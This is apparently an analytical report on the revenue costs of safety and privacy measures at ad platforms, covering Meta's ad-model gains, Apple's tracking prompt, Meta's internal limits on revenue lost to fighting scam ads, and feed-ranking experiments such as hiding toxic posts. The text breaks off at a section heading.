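- In the second quarter of 2025, a large model called GEM, which passes what it learns to hundreds of smaller ad models, raised conversions by 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook's feed, according to Meta (2025).
- In the third quarter, extending a shared model to app ads raised conversions for those ads by nearly 3%, and a test of a more powerful ranking model raised them by more than 2% on Instagram, as reported in PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*.
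- Since the last quarter of 2025, a new ranking model on Instagram has raised conversions by 3% and the click-through rate by 5% among the users it covers, according to Meta (2026).
- Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) credits models of user histories, along with other improvements, with a cumulative 6% more conversions on Instagram and 3% on Facebook.

These figures overlap, so adding them up would count some gains twice. They come from Meta, which wants advertisers to spend more, and most of the announcements don't describe the experiments. They also measure conversions, which are sales for the advertiser, rather than Meta's revenue.

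Only Xiong and colleagues connect all three steps. They put the business impact of their 4.3% increase in conversions at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Meta's total revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, so a gain of $200 million to $900 million would be 0.1% to 0.45% of it. This is much smaller than 4.3%, partly because the conversion figure covers only part of Meta's business. Most of the remaining difference is probably because advertisers set budgets. If an advertiser budgets $10,000 for the month and gets 4% more sales from it, Meta still receives $10,000. Meta's revenue rises only when the advertiser decides that ads have become a better investment and raises the budget.

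A/B tests are badly suited to measuring that decision. If the two groups in a test draw on the same budgets, a better model may use up money that the other group would have spent. Pinterest prevents this by giving both groups identical budgets, according to *MTMD* (2025), a paper on the company's ads. As a result, Pinterest does not track revenue in these tests, although the paper calls it presumably the most important ad metric. Some companies do report revenue. In an online shop's test of a new formula for ranking sponsored products, two measures of ad revenue rose by 0.43% and 1.24%, according to *Marginal Expected Revenue for Jointly Ranking Auction and Fixed-Price Listings* (2026). But that test changed how the shop scored ads rather than making its predictions more accurate.

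If the effects are roughly proportional, the results from *LLaTTE* imply that advertisers on those parts of Facebook would lose about 1.7% of their conversions if normalised entropy were 0.1% worse. Meta would lose about $80 million to $360 million a year, or 0.04% to 0.18% of its revenue. Its loss might be higher after a year or two, once advertisers had adjusted their budgets.

### The data that Apple's prompt removed

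In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If someone refuses, as many people did, the app cannot read the phone's advertising identifier. Meta had used this identifier to recognise, for example, that someone who saw an ad for shoes on Instagram later bought them in a shop's app.

Meta could still see what people did on Facebook and Instagram, but it lost much of its information about what they bought afterwards. Its predictions got worse because its models had fewer recorded conversions to train on and less information about each person's past purchases. Advertisers also found it harder to tell which ads had worked, so an effective ad could look like a waste of money.

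*LLaTTE* tested a model on 1,000 past events per person and varied the mix of ad views and conversions. Normalised entropy was 0.15% worse with ad views alone than with an equal mix. In other experiments, about half of an improvement in this model carried over to the model that ranks the ads. On that basis, losing purchase histories would worsen normalised entropy by roughly 0.08% in live use, four times the 0.02% that the paper treats as enough to affect revenue measurably. Apple's prompt did more damage than this for people who refused tracking, because it also removed conversions that Meta needed for training and for its reports to advertisers.

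*Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment with Meta's advertisers. For a random share of users, the researchers targeted ads at people likely to click, using only data from Meta's own apps, instead of at people likely to buy, as usual. Without data from outside Meta's apps, the median advertiser's cost of winning one additional customer rose by roughly a third. Some of the researchers worked at Meta, which was campaigning against Apple's policy, but the random assignment makes the result hard to dismiss.

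That figure describes a complete loss of outside data, while Apple's prompt affected only iPhone users who refused permission. Aridor, Che and colleagues studied the prompt in *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (2024), using records from online shops. Without random assignment, they compared campaigns and firms that depended on the lost data to different degrees. Meta campaigns aimed at purchases became less effective relative to those aimed at clicks, and shops that relied heavily on Meta lost revenue relative to shops that relied on it less. Advertisers therefore bore a good part of the damage, as in the example with A and B.

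### Meta's revenue in 2022

In February 2022, Meta's finance chief, David Wehner, told investors that Apple's changes would reduce the company's revenue that year by roughly $10 billion, or about 8% of its 2021 revenue of $117.9 billion. Meta had the most data, but it did not publish the calculation and had a reason to blame Apple for a weak forecast, so the estimate is best read as a rough upper guess.

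Meta's revenue grew by 37% in 2021. In 2022 it fell by 1%, to $116.6 billion, the first annual decline since the company went public. The tracking prompt accounts for only around a fifth of this slowdown, because adding back the full $10 billion would turn the 1% decline into growth of about 7%.

Several other things went wrong that year. A strong dollar reduced the value of foreign sales, and at constant exchange rates Meta's revenue would have grown by about 4%. Online shopping was returning to normal after its pandemic boom. Inflation and the war in Ukraine made advertisers cautious. People were spending more of their time on TikTok, and Meta responded by promoting its own short videos, which carried fewer ads and earned less per minute than the feed they replaced. The average price of an ad on Meta's services fell by 16% over the year. Worse targeting would lower prices, but so would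 weak demand or a larger supply of cheap ad space in videos.

Other companies' results help separate these causes, because a strong dollar and a weak economy affected them too. Google's search revenue grew by about 9% in 2022, and Amazon's advertising revenue by about 21%. Neither depended much on the data Apple had cut off. Amazon knows what people buy in its own shop. Google's search ads respond to what the person has just typed, and the US Department of Justice argued in its case against Google that this is why privacy initiatives and limits on cookies don't affect them. Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, had lost the same kind of data as Meta, and its revenue growth fell from 64% to 12%.

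Apple's prompt also hurt some of Meta's rivals, which probably limited Meta's losses somewhat. An advertiser unhappy with Instagram would have met the same problem on Snapchat, but could still move money to Google or Amazon, whose ads had become more attractive by comparison. If Meta adopted a privacy measure on its own, advertisers would have even more places to go, so the measure could cost Meta more than Apple's prompt did for the same loss of accuracy.

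### How Meta recovered

Meta's revenue rose by 16% in 2023 and by 22% in both 2024 and 2025. Within a year of the decline, it was well above its 2021 level, even though Apple's prompt was still in place.

Meta did this partly by getting more out of the data it still had. GEM learns from what people do with ordinary posts as well as ads, and it processes sequences of up to thousands of events per person. The architecture Meta described in late 2025 gained four times as much ad performance from a given amount of data and computing power as Meta's original ranking models. Better methods can make up for missing data, although a model that also had that data would presumably do better still.

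The recovery was also expensive. GEM trains on several thousand of the latest chips, and Meta increased the computing power used to train it fourfold in 12 months, according to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026). Better models also explain only part of the growth, because Meta showed many more ads, earned more from short videos and benefited from heavy spending by Chinese exporters. No public evidence shows how much revenue Meta would have had in 2025 if Apple had never introduced the prompt, so the prompt may well have kept reducing Meta's revenue long after the total recovered.

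European regulators could cause a similar loss. Under pressure from the European Commission, Meta offers users in the EU a version of its services with less personalised ads. In October 2025, it warned investors that further changes to this offer could significantly reduce its European revenue as early as that quarter (Meta, 2025). A company has reason to describe such risks in strong terms, to protect itself legally and to discourage the regulator. But the warning is consistent with what happened in 2022, because if more people accepted the offer, Meta would lose data about them much as it did with Apple's prompt.

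### Noticeable and survivable costs

Ad companies can detect a very small drop in model quality caused by a safety measure. Xiong and colleagues put the threshold at 0.02% of normalised entropy for Meta, and Ling and colleagues put it at 0.03% of AUC for Bing. By the same proportional reasoning as before, a 0.02% drop in quality would cost Meta about $16 million to $70 million a year. A safety team proposing a measure with that effect would therefore have to justify a visible loss, even though it would be less than 0.04% of revenue.

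A ban on using purchase histories would be a larger step. If the loss in live use were 0.08%, Meta would lose very roughly $60 million to $300 million a year. Advertisers on the affected parts of Facebook would lose a little over 1% of their conversions, which is less than Meta has gained from single launches in recent years. The company could probably make up for the ban within months, but its engineers would see it as losing most of the benefit of a good project. A stricter rule that also stopped Meta from training on purchases would cost much more. The field experiment by Wernerfelt and colleagues is a better guide to what advertisers would lose under that rule.

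Meta survived a much larger loss. By its own estimate, Apple's prompt cost it $10 billion in revenue in a year, over a hundred times the smallest loss its engineers would notice. If Meta's costs had stayed the same, that would have cut its operating profit by about a fifth from the $46.8 billion it made in 2021. Profit fell further, to $28.9 billion in 2022, largely because Meta was also spending heavily on staff, data centres and virtual reality, but it was still 25% of revenue. Snap also survived, even though it was already losing money when the prompt arrived.

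None of this shows that Meta would willingly accept a cost of 8%, or even 1%, because it campaigned publicly against Apple's prompt and could not refuse it. Its internal limits on how much revenue it would give up to fight scam ads are better evidence of what it accepts voluntarily.

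## Meta's limits on revenue lost to fighting scam ads

Companies rarely publish how much revenue they would give up for safety. In November and December 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents that included such figures. Staff in finance, engineering, lobbying and safety wrote the documents over four years. The stories are collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view", but he mostly disputed what the figures meant.

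The documents show how much revenue Meta's managers would agree to lose for a safety measure, in this case removing ads for scams and banned goods. Removing these ads loses Meta paying customers but doesn't make its models less accurate, so the documents can't show how much revenue depends on model quality. However, a dollar lost to worse predictions presumably matters just as much to the managers.

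### The 95% threshold and penalty bids

Before an ad auction, a model estimates the probability that the advertiser is committing fraud. Meta bans the advertiser only if that probability is at least 95%.

If the model is well calibrated, 1,000 advertisers with a score of 80% include about 800 scammers and 200 honest businesses. At a threshold of 95%, all 1,000 stay. Lowering the threshold to 80% would remove the 800 scammers, but also the 200 honest businesses.

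Among advertisers who score exactly 95%, there are 19 scammers for every honest business. A 95% threshold therefore suits a company that considers one wrongful ban as bad as 19 missed scammers. At 80%, the ratio is 4 to 1. Wrongful bans harm small businesses, but Meta also has a financial reason to prefer a high threshold, because victims bear most of the harm from missed scammers and Meta can lose revenue even from correct bans.

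Meta was lenient even with advertisers it had caught. A small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes.

Since 2024, Meta has made likely scammers who score below 95% pay more to win auctions, through surcharges it calls "penalty bids". In an invented example, the surcharge is 20%, and the two best honest ads in an auction are worth 5 cents and 4.8 cents to their advertisers. A suspected scammer willing to pay 7 cents wins with or without the surcharge, but pays 6 cents instead of 5 with it, so Meta gains 1 cent. A suspected scammer willing to pay only 5.5 cents would have won and paid 5 cents without the surcharge. With it, the best honest ad wins and its advertiser pays 4.8 cents, so Meta loses 0.2 cents. Stone said that tests in the months after the launch showed fewer scam reports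 and slightly lower ad revenue, so the losses seem to have outweighed the gains.

Removing scam ads costs Meta less than those ads bring in, because other ads take their place. Without penalty bids, banning either scammer in the example would cost Meta 0.2 cents, reducing its income from 5 cents to 4.8. With penalty bids, banning the scammer who pays 6 cents would cost Meta 1.2 cents, so penalty bids can make a later ban more expensive.

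### The 0.15% guardrail

In the first half of 2025, Meta did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, according to a February document. That was about $135 million out of $90 billion. "Let's be cautious," the manager in charge wrote. "We have specific revenue guardrails." The limit covered revenue lost from blocking harmless ads by mistake as well as from blocking scams.

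Stone replied that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Both accounts could be true if the team planned around the figure but could ask to exceed it.

Meta's guardrail of 0.15% of revenue was very low compared with the other costs in these markets. Losing one IS point cost Google's search business four to seven times as large a share of its revenue. At Meta's operating margin of around 40%, losing 0.15% of revenue reduces profit by less than 0.4%. For all of 2025, the guardrail would have come to about $300 million, so a ban on using purchase histories in ad ranking might just have fitted within it.

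Every six months, Meta earned $3.5 billion from scam ads that it thought carried a higher legal risk, such as those falsely claiming to be from a well-known brand. The guardrail on lost revenue was about 4% of that amount. Meta could have removed all of these ads and stayed within the guardrail only if other ads had replaced about 96% of the revenue.

Meta estimated that ads for scams, illegal gambling and other banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion. In October 2024, executives presented a plan to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and afterwards set targets for cutting that share to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it.

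The first target alone would reduce the share of revenue from banned ads by 2.8 percentage points, far more than the 0.15% guardrail. Meta could meet both if other advertisers paid nearly as much for the same space. Revenue growth also helps, because the targets are shares of revenue. *Meta's ad revenue gains 26%* (Rijo, 2026) reports ad revenue of $63.1 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Meta could meet its 2026 target of 6% and still earn about $15 billion a year from banned ads, almost as much as it did in 2024.

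Meta's staff expected fines of up to $1 billion. In a November 2024 document, they concluded that six months of revenue from the legally riskier scam ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation.

Stone denied that this was company policy and said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. A fall that large suggests Meta did reduce scams, but reports are a rough measure. In 2023, safety staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages, which gave users little reason to keep reporting.

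### The China team

Meta's services are blocked in China, but Chinese companies can use them to advertise abroad. These companies spent $18.4 billion on Meta ads in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19% of its Chinese revenue came from scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content. Most of the ads came through 11 large agencies with special protections. When Meta's systems flagged an ad from one of these agencies, it stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days.

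Meta set up a team to deal with the problem. In the second half of 2024, the team reduced the share of banned ads from 19% to 9%. At 2024 revenue, that reduction is worth about $1.8 billion a year, or 1.1% of Meta's total. The actual loss would have been smaller, since other advertisers would have filled some of the space.

Late in 2024, Meta asked the team to pause its work, following what a document called an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies. Newly verified agencies brought in $240 million a year, half of it from ads that broke Meta's rules, and Meta reimposed the freeze. By the middle of 2025, banned ads again brought in about 16% of Meta's revenue from China.

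Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure, but had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) also reports Stone's claim that the teams had doubled their goal for reducing scams. A shift to global work does not explain why Meta gave up a gain it had already made, though it might have reduced scams in other countries. In February 2025, managers wrote that they would no longer try to bring Chinese ads up to the standard of the rest of the world, and would aim only to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said that this let Meta concentrate on the most serious harms worldwide.

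In May 2025, Meta staff found 800 Chinese ad accounts that had brought in $28 million from banned ads in one month. Agencies with protected status controlled the accounts behind more than three quarters of this spending. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish those agencies, a colleague said no because "the revenue impact is too high". At that rate, the banned ads would bring in about 0.2% of Meta's revenue over a year, but punishing the agencies could have cost more because they also sold legitimate ads.

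The enforcement team proposed closing only the worst accounts, which brought in $2.8 million a month from harmful ads, or about 0.02% of revenue. It still wanted to check that colleagues responsible for ad growth did not object. Stone said that these figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

### The cost of verifying every advertiser

After Meta bans a scammer, they can return with a new email address and an invented name. Meta could make this harder by verifying every advertiser's identity. Its staff estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to introduce and reduce total revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. About 45% of Meta's ad revenue that year came from unverified advertisers, so the staff evidently expected to keep most of the revenue from those advertisers.

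Meta could have afforded to lose 4.8% of its revenue. Its operating profit in 2024 was $69.4 billion, a margin of 42%. If its other costs had stayed the same, the lost revenue would have reduced that profit by about 11%, or by 14% if Meta had also paid the $2 billion that year. It would still have made almost $60 billion, a margin of 38%. Even in 2022, when its profit was much lower, costs on this scale would have left it with more than $21 billion. The expected loss was also smaller than the 8% revenue loss that Meta attributed to Apple's tracking prompt.

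The lasting loss might have been below 4.8%. Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's ad integrity work, told Lazarus that when people stop trusting ads, the ads work less well for every advertiser. David Agranovich, Meta's director of global threat disruption, similarly told reporters that "scams are bad for business", according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads amid accusations*. If they are right, honest advertisers would gradually pay more as scams disappeared, much as Google's business benefited after it halved the number of ads on its mobile pages. Neither Leathern nor Agranovich estimated the size of the effect.

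Meta nevertheless refused to bear the cost, which was 32 times the guardrail as a share of revenue. It could have introduced verification in any country in less than six weeks, but it adopted what staff called a "reactive only" stance and would verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

Meta's leaders considered verifying every advertiser. In November 2024, strategy staff suggested that the company commit to this, partly so that it could choose its own timetable and definitions. They planned to announce the commitment in the first half of 2025, but Meta postponed the announcement and then cancelled it, according to the full Reuters story in Interaksyon's *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). The documents contain no reason for the cancellation. Cost is the most likely explanation, given how much staff wrote about it, but Reuters could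 not confirm this.

Stone said verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other tools. Meta's tests partly support this, since the immediate drop in scam ads was at most 29% in the countries that required verification. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta a price of at least $20 per advertiser, which one document described as too much. Stone said Meta turned the company down because its process was too slow.

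Meta tried to prevent Japan from imposing a verification rule. Its staff identified the words people used to search for scams in its public ad library, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. Japan did not impose the rule. Stone pointed out that the deleted ads also disappeared from Facebook and Instagram, so users did benefit. But staff described the aim as making scams "not findable" for regulators and journalists. They later used the same method in other countries.

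### Google's choice and Taiwan's rule

Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90% of them. Meta had refused to take this measure. The cost to Google may have been lower, since spreading the work over several years gave advertisers time to adjust, but Google has not published that cost.

Google's decision weakens the argument that verification would have put Meta at a disadvantage, because honest advertisers who disliked identity checks would have faced them at Google too. A consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business found that Google checked identities thoroughly there and that TikTok was stricter than Meta. In April 2025, Meta's staff reviewed online forums where scammers exchange advice and concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google.

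In 2023, after a surge in investment scams, Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Regulators were unhappy with Meta's response and extended the requirement to all advertisers in 2024. They told Meta it would be fined $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

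Interaksyon reports that about 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, had broken its rules, which implies total sales there of about $1.9 billion. If Meta's profit margin in Taiwan was the same as its worldwide margin, fines for around 4,400 unverified scam ads a year would have wiped out its profit there. In 2025, Taiwan fined Meta for only four violations, about $590,000 in total.

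Taiwan's digital ministry said its stricter rules had reduced ads for investment scams by 96% and ads that impersonated someone by 94%. Those reductions are much larger than the 29% in Meta's tests, but Taiwan had also built its own system for scanning ads and a website where citizens could report them.

Complying with Taiwan's verification rule cost Meta little, because many scammers advertise in several countries at once. When Meta blocked their ads in Taiwan, its system showed them more often in other countries, which recovered much of the revenue and moved the harm to users there. Meta could not shift ads this way if verification were required everywhere, so universal verification would cost it more than the Taiwan case suggests.

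### Policy and lawsuits in 2026

Meta has since accepted a large part of the measure. In March 2026, it said in *Meta Launches New Anti-Scam Tools* (Meta, 2026) that verified advertisers would account for 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. The rest would come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. Asked why the goal was not 100%, Meta told The Record that verification worked best as part of a risk-based approach.

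If Meta can tell which businesses are low-risk, this plan could stop most of the scammers that universal verification would stop. Meta hasn't said how much revenue it expects to lose. Its ad revenue grew 26% in the third quarter of 2026 while the plan was under way, so any loss didn't prevent rapid growth.

The plan came after Reuters' reports had increased pressure on Meta. Two US senators had called for an investigation, and two others had introduced a bill that would require platforms to take reasonable steps to verify advertisers. The plan is therefore weak evidence of how much lost revenue Meta would accept without that pressure.

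The legal risk has grown since then. In October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads, after a similar suit by Santa Clara County in California, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). Meta may win some of these cases. In a suit over ads that impersonated two financial professionals, a federal judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling" (Law360, *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*).

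The European Union could impose a much larger penalty than the $1 billion Meta had expected. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, by failing to protect users from scam ads. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists advertiser verification among the possible remedies. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam ads in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

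The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $12 billion for 2025. Losing 4.8% of revenue to verification would have cost Meta about $9.6 billion that year. But that loss could recur every year, so even the maximum fine, if imposed only once, might not make verification the cheaper choice. Taiwan's fines gave Meta a stronger reason to comply because they increased with every ad.

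## Recommendation feeds with less personalisation or less harmful content

A recommendation feed is the stream of posts, videos or products that a platform picks for each person. A company can make its feed safer by moving harmful posts down, hiding them, or using less personal data to choose what people see, but people may then use it less. In the experiments that measured this, the loss ranged from nothing to about four fifths of the sales that recommendations brought in.

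### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens a social media app, the platform collects posts it could show. Its models predict how likely the person is to like each post, comment on it, share it and so on. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top:

score = w1 × P(like) + w2 × P(comment) + w3 × P(share) + ...

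In late 2017, people were liking, commenting on and resharing Facebook posts less than before. According to CNN's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Facebook responded with a new metric called "meaningful social interactions", for which it assigned different numbers of points to likes, comments and replies to event invitations.

In an invented example, a like earns a post 1 point and a comment earns it 15. A holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. A political insult has a 4% chance of a like but a 3% chance of a comment, because people want to argue with it. It scores 0.04 + 0.45 = 0.49 and ranks first. If a comment earned only 2 points, the photo would rank first, with 0.12 to the insult's 0.10.

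Real rankings seem to have a similar tendency. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users how individual tweets made them feel about each political side. Tweets picked by Twitter's engagement ranking tended to make them think better of their own side and worse of the other, compared with tweets from a chronological timeline.

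A platform can counter this by subtracting a penalty for predicted harm. Suppose a classifier gives the insult a 60% chance of being toxic, and the penalty is 0.5 times that probability. The insult's score falls from 0.49 to 0.19, and the photo now ranks first. The top post's predicted engagement drops by almost half, from 0.49 to 0.25. But a real feed has many more candidates, and if the next one scored 0.47, the loss would be only 4%. A chronological feed loses much more predicted engagement because it ignores all the scores.

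Targeted changes should therefore cost a platform little revenue unless people find harmful posts much more engaging than anything it could show instead.

### Time spent as a stand-in for revenue

Social media companies get the vast majority of their revenue from advertising (ProMarket, *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025). A platform's revenue is therefore roughly the number of users times minutes per user, ads per minute and price per ad. Feed experiments mostly measure minutes, sessions (separate visits) and retention (the share of users who still use the platform after some time).

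In 2015 Netflix's revenue came from monthly subscriptions, so an extra hour of viewing brought in nothing by itself. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) explains that the company still measured viewing time because it was strongly correlated with retention, and changing retention by even 0.1 percentage points took a very meaningful improvement.

Such a difference is also hard to detect. If half of the members in a test stay, Netflix needs about 2 million members in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two groups of n members is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n), which is 0.05 points for 2 million, and an effect must be about twice the standard error to be distinguished from chance. By this formula, an experiment with 750 people split evenly into two groups could detect only a difference of about 7 points in the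 share who stay. Academic experiments of that size can measure changes in minutes of use, but they could easily miss a loss of 2% or 3% of users.

Time spent on a service is an imperfect proxy for revenue. More of Netflix's tests raised viewing than raised retention. Revenue per minute also varies, as Meta found in 2022 when people moved to short videos that carried fewer ads.

### The value of personalised ranking

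Gomez-Uribe and Hunt estimated that personalisation and recommendations together saved Netflix more than $1 billion a year, or around 15% of its 2015 revenue of about $6.8 billion. The recommender influenced about 80% of the hours people watched, and the rest came from search. A typical member lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, and was then substantially more likely to give up on Netflix.

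The estimate of $1 billion a year is old, and Netflix did not publish the calculation, but it did report that years of work on recommendations had reduced monthly cancellations by several percentage points. With 65 million members, a reduction of 2 points would prevent 1.3 million cancellations a month, or nearly 16 million a year. The saving would then be about $64 per cancellation prevented, which is plausible for the lost fees and the cost of finding a new member.

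*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, by Tianshu Sun and colleagues, describes an experiment with 555,800 customers of Alibaba, the Chinese online shopping company. For a random group of them, Alibaba stopped using personal data to choose the products on its home page. The system could still use data about products and sellers, but not the customer's demographics or what they had looked at and bought before.

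The click-through rate on recommended products fell by 75% and the value of purchases by 81%, according to *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a summary from USC Marshall, Sun's business school at the time. CKGSB (2024), the Beijing business school where Sun later worked, adds that page views fell by about 34%. The number of different products on customers' home pages dropped from 4 million to around 280,000, and the top 1,000 products filled 90% of the places. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their sales, and leading sellers lost 79%.

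These figures probably cover only purchases that began on the home page. If people view 34% fewer pages and click 75% less often on each, they make about 84% fewer clicks, which is very close to the fall in purchases. Customers could still search for what they wanted, so Alibaba as a whole would have lost much less than 81% of its sales. Alibaba also switched off the data suddenly, and its engineers might have built a better system without personal data if they had needed one permanently.

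Even without ranking, social media feeds can show posts from the accounts a person follows, an advantage the shop's home page lacked. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first during the 2020 US election. Over three months, these users spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active.

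Removing the ranking had mixed effects on safety. People saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. A company that gave up ranking to make its feed safer could therefore lose a lot of revenue without clearly achieving that.

On X, formerly Twitter, turning the ranking off had a smaller effect. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 study in which users in the United States were paid to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, most had used the ranked feed before. Those who switched to the chronological feed scored 0.06 standard deviations lower on an index of engagement than those who kept the ranked feed, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.12 to +0.01). About 79%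 of those who switched said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 80.5% of those who kept the ranked feed.

Turning the ranking on had a clearer effect. It raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.25) among people who had previously used the chronological feed. The two confidence intervals are wide enough that the true effects of turning ranking on and off could be the same size. But Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed led people to follow new accounts, and that they kept following them after the ranking was turned off. A chronological feed therefore keeps some of the benefit of earlier ranking, so a test that turns ranking off could understate the value of ranking.

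Revenue and engagement can also move in opposite directions. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) reports leaked results from a February 2018 test in which a Facebook researcher almost completely switched off ranking for 0.05% of users. Engagement dropped significantly, people hid 50% more posts, and they saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow. Yet Facebook made more money, because people scrolled for longer to find something interesting and so saw more ads. The bug that gave Bing's users terrible search results raised revenue for much the same reason.

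Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) points out that annoyed users might eventually have left. The three-month study partly supports this, because its participants spent less time with an unranked feed. Users may search harder at first and then come back less, as Bing's users did in 2011.

Better ranking can still substantially increase the time people spend on a mature platform. In October 2024, Meta said that improvements to its AI had increased time spent by 8% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram, according to *AI-Driven Algorithm Increases Screen Time Of Facebook, Instagram Users*. A safety change that reduced time on Facebook by 2% would cancel about a quarter of Facebook's gain.

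### Hiding toxic posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested a much narrower change. It used the same technique as the experiment that removed targeted ads from Facebook, which some of the same researchers ran. In the summer of 2022, 742 people installed a browser extension for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The extension recorded everyone's activity for two weeks, then hid toxic posts and comments from 391 of them for six weeks without notifying them.

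The extension scored each text for toxicity from 0 to 1 and hid anything above 0.3. A score of 0.3 means that about three in ten people would call the text toxic. This threshold is low, since the makers of one such scoring tool suggest 0.7 for research on harassment. The extension removed 7% of the posts, comments and replies that people would have seen, and the average toxicity of the remaining text was 73% lower than in the control group.

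People in the treatment group spent 1.3 minutes less per day on Facebook, a drop of 9.2%. They also saw 2.3 fewer ads per day on Facebook, a drop of 27%, and 0.5 fewer on Twitter, a drop of 6%. At the 2022 average price of $6.72 per thousand ads shown, Facebook lost about 1.5 cents per user per day, or about $5.60 per year. The researchers estimated that the two platforms lost $440 in total across all users during the experiment.

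Hiding posts changes a feed in other ways too, so people might have left for reasons unrelated to toxicity. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that the mix of topics had barely changed. In their survey experiment with 4,120 people, participants were 18% more likely to open the comments under a toxic post than under a milder one, which suggests that toxic posts make people curious.

People do not always enjoy what they are curious about. When asked how much money they would want for reading similar posts, participants showed some signs of wanting more for a hateful post than for a neutral one. There was no such sign for a post with swearing, which they found more entertaining than a clean version. A platform that hid hateful posts but not swearing might therefore get most of the benefit at a lower cost. The field experiment hid both, so it can't confirm this.

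The loss of time probably overstates what a platform would lose if it made the change itself. The extension could only delete posts after Facebook had chosen them, and the next posts moved up. Facebook's ranking did not adjust, and kept selecting as much toxic material for these users as for everyone else. Facebook itself could have looked for other posts that each person would like, and put ads in the gaps. The participants were also unusual. Most had clicked on a Twitter ad, and on average they did more than half of their Facebook and Twitter browsing on a computer.

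On the other hand, the extension did not work on phones, so people could still see toxic posts there. Hiding them everywhere might have reduced time spent further. With only 742 users, the estimates are also imprecise, particularly the 27% fall in ads, which is three times the fall in time spent.

Some of the lost time went to rivals. People who had toxic posts hidden from their feeds spent 1.8 minutes more per day on 38 other websites, a 22% increase, mainly on other social media such as Reddit. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a large experiment with randomised feeds, in which the users most drawn to toxic content were more likely to spend additional time on other platforms when their feed changed, although this result could be chance (p = 0.06). As at Bing, a modest average loss can include large losses among a few people.

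Advertisers might pay more to appear in a cleaner feed, which would offset some of the cost, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues doubt it. They note that the price of a thousand ads on Twitter fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, after Elon Musk's takeover raised advertisers' concerns about what their ads appeared next to, and then recovered to $2.23 in 2024. They see this as a sign that advertisers respond weakly to toxicity. However, a 61% fall in price is a very large loss for that year. The takeover also changed much more than moderation, so the episode is poor evidence either way.

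### Moving posts up or down

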